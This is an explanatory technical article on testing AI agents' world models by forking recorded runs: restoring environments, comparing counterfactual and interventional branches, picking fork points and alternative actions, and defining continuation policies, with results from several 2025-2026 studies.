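# Evaluating agent world models by predicting outcomes from forked trajectories

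## What a forked-trajectory test is

A forked-trajectory test measures how well a model predicts the consequences of actions. An evaluator takes a recorded run of an AI agent, restores the agent's environment to its state at a chosen step, and tries several different actions from there. The model being tested predicts what each action will lead to, without seeing the results, and the evaluator checks the predictions against what happened. No standard protocol has this name. Researchers working on text games, software, web pages and robots developed the parts separately, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and many studies include only some of them.

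### Agents, environments and world models

An agent is a system that pursues a task by acting, and its environment is whatever its actions affect, such as a file system, a web shop, or a table with a robot arm over it. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the output of a shell command, and chooses an action, such as the next command. It may also receive a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent usually sees only part of the environment's state, and the rest is hidden state. For example, a terminal shows the output of the last command but not the contents of every file on the disk. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run. The history at a given step is the trajectory up to that step, and the agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action.

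The term "world model" is looser. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it attached to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict and act at once. For forked tests a narrow sense is enough: a world model predicts what an environment will do next, given the history and an action. Zhu writes this as a probability distribution over the next observation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, include the reward as well, which gives

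p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, aₜ is the action at that step, and oₜ₊₁ and rₜ₊₁ are the observation and reward that follow. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can predict the result of a hypothetical action without touching the real system, so an agent can consult the model before running a command it could not undo.

Zhu also defines a model that doesn't use the current action, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ), and predicts what usually comes next. This model can score about as well on ordinary accuracy as one that uses the action, and forked tests are mainly meant to tell the two apart.

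### The test in five steps

Suppose that an agent has to repair a damaged database with 100 recorded fields. By step 12 it has read the error messages and has three options. Action A runs a repair script, action B edits a single field by hand, and action C only reads another log file. After each of them the agent works on to the end of the task, ten times over, with these invented results:

| Action at step 12 | Fields changed, of 100 | Successful continuations, of 10 |
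|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 6 |

Action C changes nothing but still leads to success more often than action B, so a predictor can't judge how likely an action is to succeed from the size of its immediate effect.

1. The evaluator logs a run. The agent works on the database, and the evaluator records every observation, action and reward. In this run the agent took A at step 12, so the branch that begins with A is the logged continuation.
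2. The evaluator restores the environment to the fork point, here the moment just before step 12, by loading a saved snapshot or replaying the recorded actions.
3. The evaluator executes several branches. A branch is one action or action sequence together with what follows it. Since a single action rarely finishes a task, some agent or rule must choose the later actions, and this is the continuation policy. In the example the original agent plays that part.
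4. The evaluator collects predictions. The predictor, which is the model under test, receives the history and one of the three actions, but no results from any branch. It may have to give the new values of the fields (state prediction) or the chance that the repair will succeed (outcome prediction).
5. The evaluator scores the predictions against the restored runs. Because all three branches share one history, differences between them can come only from the actions and from chance.

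A predictor with a good model of this database would predict which three fields A changes, which one B changes, and that C changes none. Its forecasts of success would be near 80% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C.

Wang, Gao and colleagues ran a version of this test in CEO-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a company week by week. They continued each of 60 companies from a shared history in three ten-week branches: one spent heavily on growth, one cut costs, and one received no special instruction. The predictor received the shared history and the actions from one branch, and had to predict that company's later cash, subscribers and other figures. It did not receive the instruction behind the branch, or the actions and results of the other two.

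### Why predicting the log is not enough

A test that is easier to run doesn't require restoring the environment. The evaluator holds out some recorded runs, stops each one at some step, and has the predictor generate the next observation given the action the agent actually took. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, this way from 2,170 turns sampled from the runs of five strong models. The log already contains the true answers, and the situations are ones that agents encounter while working.

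The weakness is that a predictor can do well on a log while ignoring the action. A logged action came from a policy, and the policy chose it on the strength of the history, so the history already gives much of the action away. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, put this as an equation. In the notation above, for a policy π that picks action a with probability π(a | hₜ), it reads

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σₐ p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a) π(a | hₜ)

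The left-hand side is the model without an action. It averages over the actions the policy tends to take, and a network trained on that policy's runs may learn only this average. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the policy always does the same thing in the same situation, some predictor that ignores the action fits the log exactly as well as any predictor that uses it.

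The database example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the success rates in the table are exact and that, over many logged runs, the agent picks A nine times in ten at this point and C once in ten. A predictor that ignores the action will settle on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% for every case. On logged data, that forecast is off by 2 points for A and 18 for C, but the average error is only 3.6 points because A is so common. On a fork that weights A, B and C equally, the errors are 2, 38 and 18 points, which average more than 19. The forecast also can't help the agent choose between the three actions, because it is the same for all of them.

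B never appears in those logs, so no amount of held-out data could have exposed the 38-point error. Yet predicting the results of untried actions is much of a world model's purpose. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language agents, calls the role of such a model "explicitly counterfactual". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts sensitivity to interventions among the abilities that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. Finding the outcome of an untried action requires running the environment again. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) does this with CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same simulated world several times under different actions.

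A rerun might answer either of two questions. The first is what B would probably lead to from here. The second is what would have happened in this same episode, with every hidden circumstance unchanged, if the agent had chosen B. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats the second as the properly counterfactual question. Which one a fork addresses depends on how much of the hidden state and randomness it restores.

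Logged actions can also mislead when whoever chose them knew something that the recorded history omits. Suppose a technician ran the repair script only after hearing from a colleague that the damage was slight. In the technician's logs, the script is associated with success partly because the damage was slight. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) described the corresponding error in sequence models that act, which can wrongly treat their own actions as evidence about the task, and argued that such models must treat those actions as interventions. The paper adds that conditioning on the action does no harm when there is no such hidden factor.

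This doesn't prove that trained models ignore actions, since what they learn in one situation may carry over to another. But robot studies have repeatedly found models that do. In Push-T, a standard simulated task, an agent must push a block to a target, and in expert runs an agent far from the block moves towards it. Nam and colleagues found that a model trained on such runs responded less to a substituted action where the expert's behaviour was most constrained. Models trained on Push-T also did badly on Avoid-T, which has the same physics but requires the agent to stay away from the block. Perception must explain much of this failure, because predictors given the true positions coped with Avoid-T.

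Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, trained the same predictor on different data for two manipulation tasks. Its errors in predicted state were similar whether it trained on expert runs or on expert runs with random noise in the actions. But the noisy data made it about 16% better on one task, and 48% better on the other, at predicting how a small change of action would change the result. Xu and colleagues altered successful robot demonstrations, ran the altered actions in simulation and kept 484 that failed. A released robot model, for which higher values indicate success, gave 79% of these failures a value above 0.5. On average, it valued the successful action sequences only 0.002 higher than the failing ones.

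Wang, Gao and colleagues ran both kinds of test in CEO-Bench, which offers the most direct comparison. Two models that they trained to predict straight from the history averaged 81 and 82 points out of 100 on held-out logs, against 73 for repeating the last known figures. On the forks, the same two models were worse at telling the branches apart than a forecasting program that received no information about the branch's actions, a weakness that their scores on the logs had not revealed. Only the researchers' own design, which writes out each state change step by step, showed a statistically reliable response to the actions.

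### What is under test

The predictor may be a simulator, a model trained specifically to predict. For example, the Qwen Team trained Qwen-AgentWorld on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, website or phone would show next. A forked test of a simulator gives evidence about whether an agent could practise or plan inside it.

A general-purpose agent can also answer the same questions when prompted, without special training. On AgentWorldBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received only instructions to predict, scored 58.25 out of 100, close to the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model's 58.71. But an agent's score measures what it can predict on request. The agent may predict that B will fail and still choose B, because it doesn't have to make or use such a prediction when it acts.

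The remaining case is a model implicit in an agent's choices, where the agent states no prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that in some settings an outsider can reconstruct this model. Their algorithm gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues. A competent agent pursues the alternative it is more likely to achieve, so each choice carries information about how the environment behaves. With enough choices, the algorithm can estimate the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and an action). The estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer sequences of sub-goals. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, and the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results reveal nothing useful.

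In the database example, an evaluator could test a simulator's forecast for A, the repairing agent's own forecast for A, or what the agent's preference for A implies. A single preference implies little because habit would produce it just as well, so Richens and colleagues need choices across many goals. Most forked tests score stated predictions, and their results do not necessarily show what guides the agent's behaviour.

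### From reinforcement learning to ByteSized32

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, Chu and colleagues trace learned models of the environment to work by Richard Sutton in 1991. In that work, an agent learns how its environment changes and uses that knowledge to imagine futures before acting. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber split an agent into a large world model and a small controller. Imgrund and colleagues explain that delayed reward is a poor signal for training a big network but can train a small one that draws on a world model. Later systems such as Dreamer and MuZero also learned or planned with predicted futures. Researchers in this tradition have tended to judge a world model by whether it improves performance on the task, which doesn't require checking individual predictions.

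Language models made such checks easier, because states, actions and predictions could all be text. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) introduced ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a set of 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks. A model received the current state, an action and usually a description of the rules, and had to predict the next state, the reward and whether the game was over. The researchers followed a winning run of each game and recorded the result of every valid action at each step, which makes this a forked design with branches one action long.

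GPT-4, then among the strongest language models, correctly predicted at best 59.9% of transitions in which something changed. Its best accuracy was 77.1% on the direct effects of an action (turning on a tap) and 49.7% on changes that the environment makes by itself (the cup under the tap filling with water). It judged reward and completion correctly in up to 92.1% of cases when its instructions included rules, and in 61.5% when they didn't. Four of the paper's authors reached 80% on a sample where GPT-4 reached about 50%, though the sample came from the five games on which GPT-4 did worst. At 59.9% accuracy per step, a simulation would be right throughout ten steps less than 1% of the time.

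Those figures are from 2024. Li and colleagues report single-step accuracy of about 99% for later models in well-structured text environments. However, an average can hide low accuracy on the transitions where something changes. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a language model trained with reinforcement learning on the prediction task scored 63.24% overall on the ByteSized32 data, with 83.66% on transitions where nothing changed and 33.80% on those where something did.

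ByteSized32 also lacked parts of the full test. Wang, Todd and colleagues scored each transition separately, without comparing actions from the same state. Every branch ended after one action, so there was no continuation policy and no record of whether an unusual action helped later. However, their environment could write out its whole state at every step. Few environments are this easy to fork. Gaggar and colleagues, for example, could compare actions from one exact starting point only in simulation, because their method needs a more precise reset than a physical robot allows.

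## Restoring a logged run to the chosen point

An evaluator can return an environment to a fork point by loading a snapshot or by replaying the run. A snapshot is a copy of the environment's state saved during the original run. Replaying means restarting the task and repeating the recorded actions up to the chosen step.

A full snapshot holds files, memory, running processes and the state of the random-number generator. Programs compute their later random draws from that state, so restoring it reproduces the same draws. Replay, which means repeating the logged actions from the start, doesn't require access to the environment's internals, but it works only if the same actions always produce the same results and every outside service the agent touched can also return to its starting condition. One early difference can make every later step go wrong. For example, a recorded click at a fixed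 screen position will miss its button if a new advert has pushed the page down.

Replay also repeats more actions the later the fork comes. In the database example, the fork comes just before step 12, so each restoration repeats 11 actions. Testing three actions at the fork with ten continuations each takes 30 restorations, or 330 repeated actions. Some systems still use replay. According to *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), GA-Rollback, which lets language agents back out of mistakes, restores earlier states by reset and replay.

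### Planarian: snapshots for agents that use remote services

An agent often changes things outside its own machine, which a local snapshot can't restore. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container on the local machine. Its requests to remote services pass through a proxy, a program that forwards and logs each request. The system offers three operations.

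*Snapshot* waits for running commands to finish and then freezes the sandbox. CRIU saves the processes and any memory that has changed since the last snapshot, and the ZFS file system marks the current version of the disk without copying it. Planarian also records the current position in the log of remote requests.

*Rollback* returns everything to the chosen point. Since the remote service may offer no snapshots, Planarian undoes the agent's remote changes one at a time, starting with the latest. For a database, the proxy adds two statements to each change, one to save the old values and one to record which rows the change affected. It can then restore altered or deleted rows and remove new ones. The proxy refuses any request it can't undo.

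*Fork* starts a second sandbox from the saved local state and leaves the original running. The remote service can be forked too only if it supports branching, as the databases Neon and Dolt do. Otherwise Planarian disconnects the new sandbox from the service, because two branches writing to one database would interfere with each other.

In a forked-trajectory test, branches that use an ordinary remote database therefore have to run one after another. The evaluator would run branch A to the end, roll back, run B, roll back again and run C. On 50 database tasks, taking a snapshot after every request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database added only 3% to the total time.

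Taking snapshots can disturb a run even if nobody restores them. In game experiments by Guo and colleagues, an agent that could not roll back still scored higher when Planarian took a snapshot after each step. The researchers note that snapshots may shift the timing of the game's frames.

Planarian also doesn't roll back the agent's context, the text that its language model works from. It adds a description of the restored state and of what happened last time. This helps an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but in a forked test it would leak the result of branch A into branch B. ReTRAIL, built by Ye and colleagues, cuts the history back to the restored step but keeps a written reflection on the abandoned branch. With up to three attempts guided by such reflections, their agent solved 95.3% of Minesweeper puzzles, against 63.5% with one attempt. Some of that gain must come from the extra attempts,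 but the best rival method reached only 70.8% under the same rules. Knowledge carried over from one branch can evidently change the next a great deal, so an evaluator who wants comparable branches has to restore the context too.

### Copying a whole virtual machine

An agent that operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard may affect many programs at once, and copying the entire computer can be simpler than tracking each change. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, did this to find out what real consequences, in place of predicted ones, would add to an agent's choices. Their agents worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state is data that the host computer can copy. At each step the procedure ran as follows:

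1. The emulator, QEMU, saves a single checkpoint of the main machine, covering processor, memory, devices and disk.
2. Each candidate action, of which there are up to three, gets its own full copy of that checkpoint. Copies that shared data could interfere, since a change in one branch might alter another.
3. A waiting virtual machine loads each copy. The network connections in the checkpoint have gone stale by then, so the system repairs them.
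4. The system waits for every screen to settle and compares the screens using a perceptual hash, an image fingerprint that tolerates tiny differences. If any copy fails to restore, the system discards them all and launches new machines.
5. Each copy executes its action, and the agent may continue there for a few steps. A judging model picks the best action, and only that one runs on the main machine.

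In one task, the agent had to travel to Neptune in the astronomy program Celestia, and three copies of the agent each tried a different option from a tutorial. Pressing G and double-clicking both left the view on Earth, while right-clicking opened a menu with the command the agent needed.

Since the main machine repeats an action that a copy has already tried, the researchers could compare the two results. Of 237,709 states, 2,298 (0.97%) did not match. Of the roughly 40 mismatches the researchers examined by hand, around 70% were changes to web pages, such as a different advert. The rest were differences in how programs ran, such as Spotify taking four seconds to install on the main machine and more than five on a copy. These mismatches would seldom require a different plan, but they matter if a test scores everything on the screen, because a predictor can't be expected to know which advert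 will load.

### What breaks a restoration

The failures in these systems have a few recurring causes:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks and timing | A program runs slower than before, and the next action meets a half-finished screen | Wait for the screen to settle before acting |
| Network services | Pages show new content and old connections fail | Repair connections, or host a private copy of the service |
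| Other users | Someone edits the same records between two branches | Give the test its own account or database |
| Unsaved memory | Files return to their old contents, but the programs using them do not | Save processes and memory together with files |
| Agent's context | The history describes effects that no longer exist, or results from another branch | Cut the history back to the fork point |

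An evaluator can handle some of these problems only by assuming they don't occur. For example, Planarian's guarantee that local and remote state match holds only if no other user can alter the part of the service that the agent sees.

### Checking the restored state

Comparing screens misses anything that is not on the screen, but in a simulator an evaluator can compare the state itself. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that generate actions together with images of their expected results. They ran 32 candidate actions from each of 48 decision points in simulated household tasks, for a total of 1,536 branches. Their snapshots held the simulator's arrays, the buffers of the robot's controller and the state of the random-number generator. For each restored state they computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and the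 hashes matched at all 1,536 branches. They also replayed the first 16 actions of the first candidate at each decision point, to confirm that the branches had not affected one another.

A long continuation may not repeat even from an identical start. In a later check, the researchers ran one candidate to the end four times. The states, actions and outcome agreed each time, and the actions and outcome also matched the archived run. But the hashes of the controller and the random-number generator differed between runs, so the attempt to reconstruct the archived state failed its formal check. An audit found that the controller's hash included memory addresses, which can change whenever a program restarts, and that the generator's hash covered only a shortened version of its state. These faults may explain every difference, but the archive lacks the raw values needed to confirm this. Saving those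 values with the hashes would have allowed the researchers to check.

A hash also can't show how large a mismatch is or whether it matters. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Two Actions from One State*. Their model, Fork-JEPA, learns from pairs of actions executed from the same restored simulator state. On 200 starting states of Reacher, a simulated jointed arm, the largest error in joint position or velocity after restoration was 4.45 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of rounding error. The images differed by 1.99%, just under the researchers' 2% limit. They note that they checked only Reacher.

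They then deliberately made the restoration inaccurate by adding random noise to the starting state before the alternative action in each pair, and trained the model again on the resulting data. They did this for Push-T and for TwoRoom, in which an agent moves between two rooms. The table gives the share of tasks that the model's plans completed, and an action-effect score. This score measures how well a simple readout of the model's predictions explains the physical difference between two branches, as a share of variance (R²).

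| Noise, relative to the scale of the state | TwoRoom: success | TwoRoom: action effect | Push-T: success | Push-T: action effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.694 | 94% | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.704 | 94% | 0.298 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.667 | 88% | 0.279 |
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.556 | 90% | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.287 | 78% | 0.111 |

Good task performance is weak evidence that the restoration was accurate. Noise of 0.001 did no visible harm, but at 0.1 the action-effect score fell by more than half in both tasks, while success fell by 13 and 16 points. The contrast was sharper in an artificial world with four hidden zones, where the same push moves the agent differently in each zone. When the researchers moved the two starting points apart by almost nine times the action's typical effect, success on routes between zones fell only from 68% to 61%, but the error in the predicted action effects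 rose from 0.22 to 6.66 in the worst zone. That error did not rise steadily as the noise grew.

The noise is harmful because the difference between two branches then includes the difference between their starting points, and the model learns to attribute all of it to the action. In an evaluation, the same mismatch would affect the outcomes used to score predictions, so a predictor that was right about the action's effect would lose points for a difference the action did not cause.

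### Fresh randomness or the original randomness

Even an exact restoration does not determine the chance events after the fork point, such as which server answers or when a background job starts. An interventional branch samples these events again, while a strict counterfactual branch keeps them as they were in the original run and changes only the action.

The two questions can have different right answers. Suppose an agent must send a file over link X or link Y, and each link is congested half the time. In the logged run, it chose X and the file arrived. How likely is it that Y would have worked?

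| | Both links are congested at the same times | Exactly one link is congested at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional branch: send over Y with fresh randomness | 50% | 50% |
| Strict counterfactual branch: send over Y in the logged run | 100% | 0% |

The logs can't show which column applies, because each run uses one link and each link works half the time in both cases. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that a model trained only on what happened can't determine individual counterfactuals, however much data it has, without a further assumption about how the environment works. A strict counterfactual branch in a simulator supplies the missing fact, because the evaluator can observe the outcomes of both actions under the same congestion.

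The answer a predictor should give depends on what it has seen. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* describes a case in which a red car emerges from a side street during the recorded drive, and the task is to predict what the camera would have shown if the driver had accelerated. A model that receives only the history before the fork can at best give the chance that such a car will appear. To answer the counterfactual question, it also needs the logged continuation, from which it can infer that the car was there.

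The same holds for the file. A predictor that has seen only the history should assign 50% in both columns. If the evaluator scores it on a single strict counterfactual branch, it will look badly wrong or underconfident, however good it is. Over many forks chosen without regard to how the logged run ended, the 50% forecast would be correct. An evaluator who withholds the logged continuation should therefore ask for the interventional probability and judge it over many branches.

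### CG-World's conditions for a strict counterfactual

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CG-World*, set four criteria for the strict counterfactual branches in their dataset of computer-graphics scenes:

1. The branch is conditioned on a factual trajectory, one that occurred and that the dataset recorded in full.
2. It preserves the exogenous context, meaning the outside influences on the original run, and any mechanisms that the intervention does not target.
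3. It executes an alternative intervention on an action, a state or a mechanism.
4. It records the effect on that individual case, not just an average over many.

The dataset has 10,000 such branches, all in scenes where containers are moved on a desk. Half change the action, such as where a hand grips or when it lets go, and half change the physics, such as an object's mass or the level of a liquid. A branch that changes the action from a fixed starting state but does not meet all four criteria counts only as an action intervention.

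The second criterion, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the same-world constraint, is the hardest to meet. The paper warns that if background factors change as well, the comparison no longer isolates the decision. Restoring the random-number generator is not always enough. If action A uses one random draw and action B uses two, each later chance event gets a different draw in branch B than in branch A. An environment can avoid this by giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers. Nobody can restore the chance events on a live website or a physical robot.

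### Predicting a change to a run that happened

The counterfactual question requires more from the environment, but it can be easier for a predictor to answer. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a planet whose three suns move chaotically and bring lethal heat and cold. Someone who took shelter a day late and barely survived wonders whether going earlier would have helped. Imagining a new future would require predicting how the suns will move, but the survivor has already seen how they moved and only needs to work out what taking shelter earlier would have changed.

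*Counterfactual World Models* turns a similar idea into a formula. If μ(hₜ, a) is an ordinary model's average prediction for action a, the estimate for an alternative action a′ is

ôₜ₊₁(a′) = oₜ₊₁ + μ(hₜ, a′) − μ(hₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres in whichever direction it heads. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east because of an unseen current. The formula adds the 3-metre drift to the model's prediction for heading east, giving 13 metres east. In four simulated environments, this correction raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The correction fails when the disturbance changes the effect of the action itself, as when a worn motor delivers only part of each command. *WhatIf* (2026) uses the same form of correction for robot manipulation, and notes that errors common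 to both actions cancel.

Kim and colleagues also argue that when two branches draw their randomness independently, the difference in their rewards mixes the effect of the action with the difference in luck. If luck shifts the final score with a standard deviation of 10 points and the better action adds 1 point, estimating that 1 point with a standard error of 0.5 would take 800 pairs of independent branches. If both branches share the same luck, and it adds the same amount whatever the action, a single pair gives the effect exactly.

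They tested this in Chrome's dinosaur game, where obstacles appear at random and the player must jump or duck. Agents that learned from branches with shared obstacles hit 3.3% of obstacles, while agents that learned from independent branches hit 7.3%. The 7.3% figure had a standard deviation of 14 points over the 15 training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. When a learned model generated the branches, the figures were 3.8% and 7.9%.

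Sharing randomness helps when luck affects the actions in much the same way. Kim and colleagues prove that it reduces the variance of their learning signal when luck's general effect sufficiently outweighs its interaction with the action. In the file example, if both links are congested at the same times, branches with shared randomness always agree, and one pair correctly shows no difference between X and Y. If exactly one link is congested at any time, such branches always disagree, and the variance of the difference is twice what independent branches would give.

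## Choosing where to fork, what to try and who continues

The result of a forked test depends on which steps the evaluator forks from, which actions they try there, and which policy acts afterwards. Most methods for making these choices come from reinforcement learning, where researchers fork runs to find out which actions deserve credit for success. A training method can discard forks the agent learns nothing from. If an evaluation does this, its average score no longer represents the steps the agent normally encounters.

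### The fork point

The simplest rule is to pick steps at random. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in WM-PPO, a training method tested on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and school science tasks (ScienceWorld). The agent first plays a task to the end. For each of three branches, the method then picks a step of that run uniformly at random, replays the earlier actions and tries something different. Since each step is equally likely to be picked, an average over such forks estimates the average over all steps of the run. Forking at fixed intervals gives similar coverage unless the agent's actions follow a regular cycle. If an agent runs its tests at every fifth step, for example, forking every five steps could select only test steps.

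Random forks are often uninformative. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) forked ALFWorld runs wherever the agent could invoke a stored skill or skip it, and at many of these points both continuations had the same outcome.

Training methods therefore tend to fork where the agent is uncertain. The usual measure is the entropy of its policy,

H = −Σₐ π(a | h) log π(a | h)

which is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that forks at confident steps waste effort on near-duplicates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, combine entropy with the type of action. Their method for software agents gives extra weight to file edits and shell commands, none to passive reading, and forks at most four steps per run. A plain ranking by entropy can also put most forks in a few runs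 or at neighbouring positions, according to *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds a rule to spread them out.

Entropy can also mislead, because a model may be unsure how to word a step even when the outcome is already settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead proposes forking where the expected outcome shifts. Its method, belief-shift branching, was designed for training rather than evaluation, and was tested on written solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems, with no external environment. One version interrupts the model at successive points, asks for its final answer, and forks where the distribution over answers changes most. Other versions look for the same shift in the model's internal activations.

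To compare selectors, the researchers cut each solution at up to 128 line breaks and had the model finish it 16 times from each point. The share of correct answers gave a curve of the chance of success. Each selector then picked ten points, and the researchers measured how far straight lines between those points departed from the full curve. These are the averages for four models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition:

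| Selector | Error | Share of the possible improvement over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.168 | 0% |
| Evenly spaced | 4.156 | 1% |
| Entropy | 4.100 | 5% |
| Change in the model's stated answer | 4.071 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, asked which steps matter | 4.069 | 8% |
| Best selector based on activations | 3.999 | 13% |
| Best possible ten points | 2.874 | 100% |

On average, every version of belief-shift branching beat entropy, here and on a set of graduate-level science questions. But the differences were small, and even the best selector achieved only 13% of the possible improvement.

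The paper also gives an example from a single solution, where the changes in the estimated chance of success added up to 1.56 across ten belief-shift forks and 0.44 across ten entropy forks. Six of the entropy forks were clearly wasted, because all 16 completions succeeded both before and after the step. However, noise could account for much of the 1.56. The estimated chance of success averaged 82% at the belief-shift forks. If the true chance had been 82% throughout, the noise from using 16 completions per point would still have produced changes adding up to about 1.1.

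A good selector also creates a problem for an evaluator, because the dramatic forks it picks can't reveal a predictor's false alarms at ordinary steps. Suppose the choice of action changes the chance of success by 50 points at ten steps of a 100-step run and has no effect at the other 90. One predictor forecasts a 50-point difference at every step, and another forecasts no difference at any step. On the ten dramatic forks, the first is always right and the second is always off by 50 points. Over all 100 steps, the first is off by 45 points on average and the second by only 5. Dramatic forks are still informative because they test whether a predictor can detect a choice that matters, and a random sample of 20 steps would contain only about two of them.

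An evaluator can get both kinds of information by giving every step a known chance of selection. In the example, they could fork all ten dramatic steps and a random ten of the other 90, then count each randomly chosen step nine times in the average. This recovers the 45-point and 5-point errors from 20 forks. The weighting doesn't work if the evaluator forks only the highest-ranked steps, because the others then have no chance of selection. Li and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent effect in training, where their objective gives more weight to the steps their selector prefers.

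Choosing fork points based on how the logged run ended adds another bias. If an evaluator forks wherever a run soon failed, the logged actions will tend to be ones followed by bad luck, so they will look worse than they are. This bias can affect forks mined from passing and failing attempts.

### The alternative actions

An evaluator can obtain alternative actions by restoring the agent to the fork point and sampling its next action again. This produces actions the agent might really have taken, but it often repeats the original one. Gao and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts, and the agent proposed a different action in 62–67% of branches on ScienceWorld and 40–61% on ALFWorld. Their comparisons therefore come disproportionately from steps where the agent was unsure, even though they drew the steps uniformly.

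Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that resampling shows no effect at a step where the agent always chooses the same action, however much that step matters. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement". An evaluator who relies on resampling should report how often it produced a new action, and exclude forks that repeated the original action from any claim that the action made no difference.

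Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, used resampling to build training data for an agent that operates software tools. The procedure was:

1. The agent completes a task, always choosing its most probable output. The system saves the state before each decision and keeps up to ten decisions as fork points.
2. At each fork point, the agent samples two alternatives to its original decision, with some randomness.
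3. The system restores the same state and the same visible history before it executes each alternative.
4. The agent finishes each branch, again choosing its most probable output at every step.
5. A program checks whether the branch completed the task.

A task needs at most 21 completed runs: the original and two for each of ten forks. From each fork, the researchers kept at most one pair of decisions, and only if one decision led to success and the other to failure. This left 1,150 pairs. Training on them raised the agent's scores on three tool-use benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.4 points. The same filter would distort an evaluation, because it removes every fork where the alternatives did equally well.

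Resampling can't test an action that the agent would never consider. Another agent or a person can supply one, and in a small environment the evaluator can try every valid action, as ByteSized32 did in its text games. But the new action may need follow-up that the original agent can't provide. In the database example, a stronger agent might propose restoring a backup. If the original agent then has to continue and doesn't know the backup's format, the branch may fail even though the stronger agent would have succeeded.

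The remaining method is to give the agent an instruction at the fork and let it choose its own actions. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied agents that post-train language models, which means training a raw model further to perform useful tasks. In 1,338 existing agent runs, the agents changed their training strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next, so resampling would rarely have produced a change of strategy.

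The researchers took three completed runs in which Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had ten hours to improve a small model. They forked each run partway through, with the remaining time as the budget. The agent had been using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. One branch told the agent to reconsider its strategy. Another told it to switch to a named alternative that included reinforcement learning. The benchmarks were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025):

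| Branch | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged continuation | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to a named strategy | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

All three agents told to reconsider kept supervised fine-tuning and changed only details such as the data mixture, so labelling their branches "new strategy" would be wrong. The predictor should therefore receive the actions the agent executed, as it did in the business simulation CEO-Bench. If it receives only the instruction, it has to predict the agent's response as well as the environment's. An instruction also stays in the agent's context and may influence every later decision, so the evaluator can't attribute the whole difference between two branches to their first actions.

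The results favour switching, but they are weak evidence about how often it helps. The researchers chose the fork points and the alternatives after the runs had finished, and ran each branch once. Three separate runs with the same set-up and no human guidance averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval, so the switched branches beat the original continuations of two comparatively weak runs but did no better than ordinary runs. On GSM8K, the branch told to reconsider scored almost the same as the logged continuation, which makes it less likely that the original agent had just been unlucky after the fork.

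### The continuation policy

The value of a branch depends on who acts after its first action. Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use the standard definition from reinforcement learning. For a history h, an action a and a continuation policy π, the branch value is

Q^π(h, a) = E_π[R | h, a]

where R is the return, the total reward from that point on, and E_π is the average over everything that may happen while π chooses the later actions. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the branch value is the probability of success. In the database example, treating the observed rates as exact, the original agent gives values of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C.

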